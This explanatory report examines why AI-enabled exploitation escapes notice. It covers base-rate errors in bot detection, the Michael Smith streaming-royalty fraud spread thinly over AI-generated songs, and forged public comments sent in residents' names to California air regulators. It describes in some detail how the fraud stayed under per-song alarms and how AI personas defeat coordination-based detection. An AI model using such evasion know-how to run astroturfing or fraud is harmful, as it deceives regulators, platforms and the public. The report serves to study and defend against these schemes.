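# Why AI-enabled exploitation may go unnoticed: detection problems in markets, elections and institutions

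## What it takes to notice exploitation: detection, attribution and error rates

Exploitation of markets, elections and institutions means gaining money, votes or decisions by deceiving people or gaming the rules, whether or not anyone breaks a law. Traders were already doing this in eighteenth-century Amsterdam, where they spread false rumours in coffeehouses to push up share prices, as The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* recounts. AI systems now let one person or firm cheaply write, post, answer questionnaires and place trades through thousands of accounts that look independent. Most of what each account does looks ordinary to anyone who sees only that account.

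A good deal of exploitation is legal. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), describes foreign information manipulation as "mostly non-illegal" behaviour. In finance, the legal scholar Tom C.W. Lin, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, argues that securities law targets people with bad intentions and works poorly for algorithms that make decisions without any. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how common exploitation is.

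A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a history and opinions, that an operator uses to act. An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Astroturfing makes a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public support. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions by itself, such as posting, replying or filling in forms.

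### Noticing, showing AI use, attributing and measuring

A headline about catching an AI influence campaign may refer to any of four findings. Detection means establishing that exploitation is taking place. Showing that the operator used AI takes separate evidence, since people with time and a simple script can also fake a crowd. Attribution means establishing who carried out the scheme and who ordered or paid for it. Measuring the effect means working out what would have happened differently without the scheme.

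Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company, which owns Facebook, detected and disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts without naming who operated them. Most were created in Pakistan, and most were dormant. Accounts that post nothing show none of the behaviour that detection software usually looks for, but these had suspicious names. A program had apparently assembled the names without regard for Hindi convention, in combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to choose. The registrations also differed from those of ordinary new users. This evidence does not show that AI was used, because a few lines of ordinary code can combine names. Meta believes that someone was letting the accounts age to supply later scams, but it could not rule out that the people who made them also meant to use them. The accounts had not yet approached anybody, so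 there was no effect to measure.

Even where accounts are active, it is hard to show that they use AI. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods: looking for flaws by eye, running classifier software, and checking for marks of origin such as watermarks. Inspection by eye fails as the output improves, experts dispute the software's accuracy, and users can remove or fake the marks. Marks are also hard to impose on open-weight models, because anyone can download these and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use.

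Attribution requires different evidence. Pamment and Smith, in a 2022 framework for two European security centres, divide it into technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, which are not equally accessible to everyone. Platforms hold the technical evidence, such as internet addresses, login patterns and device details. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta draws on years of analysing influence networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalling that these signals might give Twitter confidence that a network was operating from China but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government had directed it. The EEAS analysed 540 incidents in 2025 and left 65% of them unattributed, although these showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

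As DiResta puts it, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections posted a total of 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. Even likes would only have shown that somebody was reading. To show that a campaign changed votes or opinions, a researcher needs a baseline from before it began and a way to rule out other causes. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information and found nine that claimed to measure any impact, all of them one-off laboratory studies.

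### Error rates and base rates

A detector of exploitation can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a real person or honest act that it wrongly flags, and a false negative is an exploitative account or act that it misses. The harm false positives do depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts, comments or trades that are exploitative.

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1% of which are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 real ones, so about half of its 19,400 flags are wrong. If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

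| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Real people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |

In general, with base rate b, catch rate t and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is bt / (bt + (1 − b)f). When b is small, most flags are wrong unless f is also very small, even if t is high. Stefan Axelsson made this point about computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. For nine flags in ten to be right in the example, where the base rate is 0.1%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one real user in 9,500.

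The base rate drops as the target narrows, so the row of the table that applies to a real platform depends on what investigators are looking for. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts of every kind made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, which is at the easier end of the table for detection. In 2026 the social network X announced that it had found a bot farm of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but DiResta points out that only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. The base rate for that campaign was therefore about a thousand times lower than for the whole farm.

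Most detectors give a score, and the platform has to choose the score at which it acts. A platform that does not want to lock out thousands of real customers (false positives) will set that threshold high, which lets more fakes through (false negatives). The pressure to set it high is worst in politics, where real people can suddenly start saying the same thing at the same time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, concede that genuine grassroots coordination often comes in bursts and is hard to tell from the malicious kind.

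The worked example also assumed that somebody knows for certain which accounts are fake. Such knowledge, called ground truth, is needed to check a detector, and it is scarce. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) pairs accounts from known operations with control accounts that used the same hashtags, and acknowledges that some of the controls may be fakes nobody has caught. If a detector correctly flags one of these, the result is counted as a false positive.

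Counting bots, meaning automated accounts, with a scoring tool can also be circular, because the researcher has to assume roughly how many there are before counting. Botometer was a popular tool that scored Twitter accounts on how much they resembled bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) shows that one of its scores assumed that about 50% of accounts were bots and another assumed 15%. This assumption greatly affects the result. If an account's behaviour is three times as common among bots as among humans, the chance that it is a bot is 75% with a base rate of 50%, about 35% with a base rate of 15%, and 3% with a base rate of 1%.

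After the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in 2025, the firm PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of 52,000 early posts on X as likely to come from bots. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reported the figure, along with the firm's finding that the earliest complaints came from humans. The share of posts that actually came from bots may differ from the share flagged. Estimating it requires the false positive and false negative rates, and the article gives neither.

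### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A list of known cases includes only exploitation that someone has detected. The fraction of all exploitation that nobody has found is called the undetected share. Estimating it takes special methods, which are described after the cases, but simple arithmetic shows why counts of known cases can mislead. If there are N schemes and searchers find a fraction d of them, the number of discoveries is N times d. Discoveries could therefore double because there are twice as many schemes or because searchers find twice the fraction of them.

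The EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, compared with 41 the year before. It found 88% of its instances on X, and gives easier access to X's data as one of the reasons. It does not monitor all regions or languages, and it calls its sample selective. Propagandists' use of AI very probably grew, but we can't tell from these counts whether it grew by the 259% they imply.

Investigators can also stop searching. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, then closed under what DiResta, who helped run it, describes as political pressure. X's takedown of the Chinese bot farm was the first it had announced in years. A chart of X's disclosures would suggest little activity during that period, but the Observatory found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as part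 of influence networks, 81 of them linked to China.

The sample of known operations is also skewed towards failure. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that operations which investigators discover quickly are less likely to have an impact. Finding that most known operations had no audience therefore doesn't show that most operations have none. Nor does it show that the hidden ones are succeeding, since they may be hidden because nobody reads them. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a company study, found that inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and concludes that operators are probably using AI for quality rather than volume. That may well be right, but similar caution applies because the study describes only the accounts that the company's method could identify.

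### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

The older way to find a fake crowd was to look for accounts that behaved too much alike, such as by posting the same text and links at the same hours. Human staff were expensive, so operators copied and pasted. AI lowers the cost of running each persona and lets every persona write differently, stay in character for months and reply within seconds. An AI swarm is a set of AI agents with lasting personas that coordinate towards one goal while varying what they say. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm adapts in real time, needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

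Fully autonomous AI swarms are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components exist but that nobody has shown such swarms in wide use. Meta also reports no extensive use of AI agents by the groups it tracks, although every influence network in its 2026 report used generative AI in some identifiable way, such as for profile photos or automated comments.

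AI has much less effect on the physical and financial side of the business. Most platforms still require a phone number for an account, and a phone number requires a SIM card, real or virtual. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for verifying one fake account in the year to July 2025: $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identity rules are stricter. A thousand verified accounts would cost about $260 in the United States and nearly $5,000 in Japan, regardless of the cost of the text they post.

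Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts' stated locations spanned many countries, but a very large number of them were run from a few devices, and Meta traced the core of the network to individuals in Nigeria. Users had been little help in finding the network because many took the posts for ordinary junk and so may never have reported them.

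Meta concludes from cases like this one that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled influence operations, since it found the networks it took down through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. But these cases don't reveal how many networks the method misses. Traces also help only if someone who can see them is looking. The platform can see the devices, the bank can see the money, and the public can see only the posts. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms may have little incentive to look, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

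The eight cases that follow were each hard to notice for a different reason. Streaming fraud can be spread over so many AI-generated songs that no single song has suspicious numbers. A regulator who receives comments in the names of real residents has to ask them whether they wrote the comments, because checking that they exist won't expose a fake. AI agents that answer opinion polls can pass for careful respondents, and AI commenters on a Reddit debate forum passed for people. In Romania's annulled election, the question was whether accounts that looked separate were acting together, which nobody can tell from a single account. Some influence operations left their clearest traces in the records of AI companies, which outsiders cannot search. When a private chatbot conversation shifts someone's politics, that person is the only human witness and may not notice the shift. Trading algorithms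 can learn tacit collusion, in which competitors keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, so there is no conspiracy for an investigator to find.

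## Streaming fraud spread thinly over AI-generated songs

Between 2017 and 2024 Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties by having automated accounts play songs he owned. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super Intelligence-Assisted* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes the case as the department's first criminal charge of its kind.

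The case is unusually well documented. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes emails in which Smith wrote down how many accounts he ran and what they did. He pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the indictment's other allegations.

### Why nobody missed the money

A streaming service generally sets aside a percentage of its revenue and divides that pool among rights holders in proportion to their plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Songwriters and performers have separate pools that both work this way. If the pool is R and there are T genuine plays and F fake plays, the fraudster collects R × F / (T + F), and everyone else loses the fraction F / (T + F) of their income.

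Suppose the royalty pool is $1 billion a year and songs get 200 billion genuine plays, so each play earns half a cent. Someone who adds 241 million fake plays collects about $1.2 million. A songwriter who would have earned $10,000 gets about $12 less. Royalties vary by more than that for ordinary reasons, and the songwriter cannot know what the correct sum would have been. Victims of ordinary consumer fraud often fail to report it, but many can at least see that money is missing.

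Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison partly because the scheme had not really affected any artist or songwriter, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this, and the formula supports them because the small losses add up to exactly what the fraudster takes.

### What AI contributed

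Smith began without AI. In October 2017 he emailed himself a breakdown of the business. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, each running 20 listener accounts, for a total of 1,040. Each listener account could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 in total. At half a cent per play, he expected $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

Paid helpers in the United States and abroad registered accounts under invented names, and at times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. Small scripts kept the songs playing. He paid for the accounts with debit cards in false names, and none of these steps required AI.

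He needed more songs, because his own catalogue was small and a single unknown song with 661,440 plays a day would have been conspicuous. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue, and later tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he complained to a co-conspirator in May 2019. Because he was the one being obstructed, his complaint is good evidence that alarms on individual songs worked.

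In 2018 Smith started working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, and in October his accounts began to play AI-generated songs. In a contract signed the following February, the company agreed to deliver between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and it eventually supplied hundreds of thousands. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles and artist names, including "Zygotes" and "Calm Baseball".

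Spread over 200,000 songs, his 2017 volume would have been about 3.3 plays per song per day, but he did not yet have the AI catalogue then, and his volume later grew. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million fake plays in one month of 2023. Over 200,000 songs, that would be about 13 plays per song per day, which is still very few for any one song.

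Prosecutors overstate how thinly the plays were spread when they write that a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs would mean only "a couple of times" for each. Over 50,000 songs, it would mean 20,000 plays each. Each song's daily plays stayed low because the plays were also spread over years.

Prosecutors also argue that improvements in the AI made detection less likely. The supplier told Smith in August 2020 that the songs were 10 to 20 times better and could now have vocals. Such improvements would have helped the songs get past a person or program that checked the audio, but not an alarm that only counted plays.

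### Who noticed, and when

Companies began to suspect Smith before he used any AI songs. In March 2018 a distributor, a firm that delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. He replied that he had no intention of committing fraud. In October the same distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases everywhere. He replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy".

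In March 2019 a streaming platform told a different distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud. The platform had evidently taken down his music and withheld money, because he wrote to demand proof of the accusation and the return of his songs. Those songs were on two albums, so the platform had probably flagged only a small catalogue. Three months later he told his partners that their total had reached 88 million plays and that the scheme was earning about $110,000 a month.

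In March and April 2023, four years after the platform's challenge, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) stopped paying Smith and confronted him. The MLC is a nonprofit that collects "mechanical" royalties, which songwriters earn when their songs are reproduced, from American streaming services and passes them on. This is the next challenge that prosecutors describe, but they give these warnings as examples, so there may have been others in between.

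Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI* reports that the MLC was suspicious because it could not see how one man was producing so much music so quickly. The size of the catalogue, which made each song inconspicuous, had therefore raised suspicion about Smith. His representatives assured the MLC that he was the "human" author and that no computer had generated any of the works. It is not public whether the MLC first noticed the catalogue or an anomaly in the plays.

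Smith had been playing AI songs for more than four years when the MLC stopped the payments, so its claim in a statement after the plea that it had "identified the fraud early" is generous. The MLC also controls only mechanical royalties. Performers' royalties and songwriters' performance royalties are paid through other channels, and prosecutors say the conspiracy continued into 2024. In an email that February, Smith was still boasting of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019.

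### Alarms per song and totals per owner

Suppose an obscure song normally gets one play a day, with a standard deviation of three. A song with 3.3 extra plays is only 1.1 standard deviations above normal, and many legitimate songs will rise that far on any given day. An alarm sensitive enough to catch it would also flag real musicians with a handful of fans.

If plays vary independently across songs, the total for all 200,000 songs has a standard deviation of 3 × √200,000, or about 1,340 plays. The excess of 661,440 plays is more than 490 times that. Spreading V fake plays over K songs reduces the excess on each song to V/K, but the owner's total still rises by V.

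Totals per artist would have shown little, because Smith invented thousands of artists. His plays were combined only in the records of those who paid him. The MLC was in a good position to notice them because it receives data from many services and pays the songwriter, whereas each distributor saw only the songs it delivered, and Smith used at least three distributors. Checks on customers' identities, which Cooke lists among the industry's defences, are therefore useful even to someone who is only counting plays, because without them one owner can look like many.

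A high total doesn't prove fraud, because a large record company may own as many songs as Smith and have far more plays. But it also has far more listeners. Smith's 661,440 daily plays came from 1,040 accounts. It would take about 132,000 fans, each playing five of his songs a day, to reach the same total.

The individual accounts were not well hidden either. To play 636 songs in 24 hours, an account has to start a new song about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Spreading the plays over more songs does not hide this pace, and the platforms could see it. Some legitimate accounts also play music all day, such as those in shops. Still, it is hard to see why so many accounts like this, all playing one man's catalogue, lasted so long, and the indictment does not explain it.

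### What the platforms stood to lose

One reason this type of fraud goes unnoticed may be that it costs a platform little directly. If a platform owes rights holders a fixed percentage of its revenue, fake plays change who receives the money but not how much the platform pays out. Smith also paid for his accounts' subscriptions, and between 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million of his royalties onto the debit cards he used for them.

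Platforms have reasons to act against streaming fraud. They need the goodwill of the record companies and artists whose shares it reduces, and their terms of service generally forbid automated plays. Apple Music and Spotify flag songs with abnormal listening and can impose penalties, including fees, according to The A.V. Club's *North Carolina man becomes first-ever guy to plead guilty to federal AI*. A platform accused Smith in 2019. None of this evidence shows that any platform deliberately ignored fraud.

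Wrongly accusing a musician also does harm, because it takes away their income. Smith relied on this, demanding proof as an innocent musician would and blaming promotion companies that he said had claimed to be legitimate. If a platform had explained its evidence in full, it would also have shown a guilty customer how it had caught him.

The obvious remedy is for companies to combine what they know. Keep Music Sound, an industry campaign, argues that streaming services, distributors and content aggregators must act together because they hold the data. In September 2026, distributors agreed to new anti-fraud measures through IFPI, the record industry's trade body (Fielding, 2026, *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*). It is too early to know whether these measures will expose schemes like Smith's sooner.

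### How much he took, and how common this is

The size of the fraud is uncertain, even with the operator's emails. Smith boasted of $12 million, and prosecutors alleged in 2024 that he had obtained more than $10 million. He agreed in his plea to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The forfeiture is the most firmly established figure legally, but it may not equal everything the scheme took.

Smith may not have kept all the proceeds, which could explain the gap. In 2019 he told his two partners that each was getting 10%, and $10 million less 20% is $8 million. This explanation is only a guess based on the arithmetic. The partners' legal status was still undisclosed when Smith pleaded guilty.

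A Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks. An appeal court raised the sentence to 24 months in February 2025 after finding more extensive fraud than prosecutors had first proved, according to Music Business Worldwide.

Nobody has a reliable figure for total streaming fraud. Houghton (2026), in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*, writes of "billions" in diverted royalties, but the inquiry he is reporting on exists largely because Congress wants to know how common the fraud is. The US Copyright Office published its request for evidence, *Music Streaming Fraud*, on 7 October 2026. The office is also seeking evidence on how streaming fraud relates to AI-generated music. Initial comments closed on 23 November, and replies are due by 21 December.

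Streaming services are best placed to supply numbers, but their numbers have limits too. To estimate what share of the plays on AI-generated songs is fraudulent, a service needs one detector to identify the songs and another to identify the fake plays. Any fake plays that the second detector misses are counted as genuine. If that detector flags half of all plays on AI songs, catches two thirds of the fakes and flags no genuine plays, the true share is 75%. The service can make this correction only if it knows what fraction of fakes the detector catches, and measuring that requires ground truth about which plays are fake.

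AI-generated songs can make up a large share of uploads but a small share of listening, because uploading 10,000 songs is cheap and most of them may never be played by a person or a bot. Even a perfect count of fake plays on AI songs would not cover all streaming fraud, because bots can also play music made by people, as Smith's did for about a year before his first AI song.

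## Public comments sent in residents' names to California air regulators

In 2025, a Southern California regulator received emails under the names of local residents, rather than invented names like those of the fake listeners in the streaming case. Several of the residents later said they knew nothing about the emails. American agencies generally invite the public to comment before adopting a rule, so anyone who can send comments under other people's names can make a small group's position appear to have broad public support.

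The regulator was the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which oversees air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It had spent nearly two years on two rules to shift homes from gas to electric furnaces and water heaters. The gas models emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules aimed for electric models to make up 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

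### The campaign and the vote

To organise opposition, the public affairs consultant Matt Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected*, Klink said that CiviClick identified real voters and emailed them, and did so twice because the district amended the rules halfway through. The second round produced three times as many letters as the first.

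CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the same interview that the company had approached more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages. That is about one message for every 25 people. If the total covers both rounds, Klink's ratio implies roughly 5,000 messages in the first and 15,000 in the second. Some people may have written in both rounds, so the messages could carry well under 20,000 different names.

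The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025 and sent them back to a committee. The interview appeared in August, so the campaign itself was not a secret. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to show that some of the supposed authors denied knowing about the emails sent in their names. Government Technology reprinted the investigation under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which overstates the findings. The reporters wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, and that the messages "may have swayed" the board.

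Clevinger has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, although he confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick offers clients AI that personalises messages. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a partial copy of a Fast Company article. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. This hints that AI wrote the messages, but simple templates can also vary a letter. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond, so a campaign could use AI to choose recipients without using it to write the messages.

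People stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. A coalition of California local governments, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), told legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 emails and that "many" people had denied signing them. In the agency's check, three people denied signing them.

### Asking the supposed authors

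Staff at the district were suspicious because most agenda items get only a handful of comments. One email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address shows that CiviClick sent the messages, but a platform sending letters with people's permission might also use one address.

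The agency then contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials out of five replies is 60%, but with so few replies the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true shares consistent with the result, runs from about 15% to about 95%. That range also assumes the five were a random sample of the people named, which they were not, because they chose to reply.

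If p is the true share of forged emails, and people whose names were misused are k times as likely to reply as genuine authors, the expected share of denials among the replies is pk / (pk + 1 − p). If only 20% of the emails were forged but the victims were angry and six times as likely to reply, 60% of replies would be denials. If 90% were forged but genuine authors were six times as likely to reply because they cared about the rules, the share would also be 60%. Both cases are plausible. In the second, people who had never written to the agency might well have taken an unexpected message from its cybersecurity team for a scam and ignored it.

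Between 3 (1.7%) and 170 (98.8%) of the 172 people could have had comments forged in their names, depending on what happened with the 167 who did not reply. The agency was right to say it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

If the three people remembered correctly, the replies show that someone sent at least three emails in residents' names without their knowledge. If the 172 were a random sample, that would suggest at least about 350 such emails among the 20,000. Some of the three may have clicked on an appeal months earlier and forgotten. A Sierra Club campaigner also reached four people on the list, and all four said they had not written. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rules, and it isn't clear how he chose whom to call, so adding his four to the agency's three would not improve the estimate.

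About 100 replies would narrow the margin of error to ten percentage points. At its 3% reply rate, the agency would have to contact more than 3,000 people to get that many, and the replies would still come only from people who chose to answer. It would learn more by picking 150 names at random and contacting them repeatedly by phone and post until most had answered. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check, but it does not appear to have published a result.

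Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered the same problem just by replying to emails from another CiviClick campaign, which supported a gas pipeline. The constituents named as senders had not sent the emails.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, citing their unusual volume. This is good evidence that the board noticed them, but weaker evidence that the emails changed anyone's mind. Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but he was speaking in a sponsored article about his own success. The close result makes his claim more plausible, since one changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the outcome.

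The board faced a lot of other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump, warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink says the opponents included almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.

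About 250 people attended the board's meeting in person or online, and many opponents worried about the cost of upgrading homes and the strain on the power grid. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025), which is scathing about the opponents, lists estate agents, chamber of commerce lobbyists, gas company spokespeople and small-city mayors among those who spoke. Some board members are local elected officials, who may care more about a mayor's objection than a stranger's email.

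Opponents had also won concessions before the vote. The district had dropped a requirement that all new furnaces and water heaters be zero-emission by a fixed date, which lowered the expected reduction in nitrogen oxides from 10 tons a day to 6, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*.

Even if the emails swayed the board, the forged ones may not have affected its decision. If a fifth were forged, the board would still have received some 16,000 genuine objections, far more than it was used to. The emails probably added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that the rules would have passed without them.

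### A smaller campaign in the Bay Area

The Bay Area Air District, which covers nine counties around San Francisco, decided in 2023 to require replacement water heaters to emit no nitrogen oxides. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, then used the Speak4 platform to send the district's board members emails requesting studies of the economic effects of air rules. The law already requires the district to do such studies, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026).

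These emails went privately to board members, so other residents could not see them. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. In March 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that at least 10 of the 85, or about 12%, were sent without the consent of the person named. This is a much firmer finding than the South Coast agency's, probably in part because 85 people are few enough for a newspaper to try to contact.

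AI's role is again unproven. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign did not use any. The Los Angeles Times corrected *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, a commentary by Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, which had said that the campaign used AI.

It is also unclear who paid for the forged emails. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Bay Area Council, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, after the Chronicle had exposed the emails. The donation shows that Chevron supported the council while it was campaigning against the rule, but not that Chevron paid for the emails. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

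The district's staff recommended in the spring that the board postpone the rule by a year. The board did so on 4 November, moving the deadline from January 2027 to January 2028 and adding exemptions for low-income owners and for homes without enough space or electrical capacity. The vote was 16 to 1, according to CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026). The Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) attributes the changes to cost and installation problems. The forgeries had been public for nearly eight months by the vote, so it is hard to argue that they fooled the board into the delay.

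### How long the facts took to establish in 2017

The largest known case of fake public comments came before today's AI writing tools. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It received 22 million comments, and investigators later found that around 18 million of them were fake. According to QOSHE's copy of the Fast Company article, one college student was behind millions of the fake comments, and half a million came from Russian email addresses. New York's attorney general fined "lead generators", companies that collect people's details for marketers, which had together impersonated millions of real people.

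The attorney general's office published its main findings in May 2021, almost three and a half years after the FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules in December 2017. Its findings were so definite partly because an attorney general can compel companies to hand over records. CiviClick and Speak4 presumably have records of who agreed to what and when, and these would settle far more than emailing residents again.

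In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* describes a later letter in which 22 state and local officials asked Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since.

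### Why volume and wording no longer help

When an agency receives 20,000 comments in a month, the number alone has never been good evidence that 20,000 people care. Until recently, people could inflate the federal government's count without writing any extra comments. The comment form on regulations.gov, the main federal site, let anyone who attached a file claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total it displayed. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe raising one count from 310 to over a million in a test. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question about how many people a commenter represented from the form on 4 September 2026.

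Genuine campaigns also produce huge numbers of comments. Supporters of the Bay Area rules organise letter-writing too, and Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invites readers to send a letter to the district.

As with fake accounts, AI removes the clue of identical wording. That clue showed that letters came from one campaign, but the text of an email cannot show whether the person named in it agreed to it.

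| | The resident approved the message | The resident knew nothing about it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | Ordinary comment or form letter | Forgery without AI |
| **AI wrote or reworded it** | Comment written with AI help | Forgery with AI |

Even a perfect detector of AI text would only separate AI-written comments from human-written ones, while the agency needs to separate genuine comments from forged ones. It would flag a letter that someone with a disability drafted with a chatbot, and miss a forgery typed by an office worker.

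A resident who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a letter is still the one commenting. CiviClick says its software works in a similar way, asking people, for example, how a tax increase would affect their budget and writing an email from their answers. This is less comfortable when the software supplies arguments the resident had never considered, but people have long signed letters that others wrote for them. A sensible test is whether the person named knowingly authorised the message before it was sent, which is what the South Coast staff asked about.

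AI could overwhelm an agency with letters even when there is no deception to detect. A British service called Objector, whose users are real people with real objections, scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes objection letters in minutes.

### California's new law

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no floor votes against the bill in either chamber, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It should take effect in January 2027.

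Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" for the purposes of the state's main laws on public participation and records. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person submitted something to an agency, but the section containing this ban sets no penalty.

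The ban covers only forgery with AI. If CiviClick and the Common Sense Coalition did not use AI, as they say, the ban would not have applied to either campaign, however many of the emails were forged. Other laws on fraud or impersonation might apply, which is one reason advocates want prosecutors involved.

The law lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that large AI companies must provide under another California law. The Assembly committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they would be little use on an email. The committee also said the effect of the definition was "not entirely clear" because no agency currently treats AI systems as people.

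Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would have to question people about whether they had used AI, and might wrongly dismiss a real person's comment or records request as machine-generated. The committee narrowed the bill in June to protect people who use AI to help them take part, but the groups' basic worry about false positives remains.

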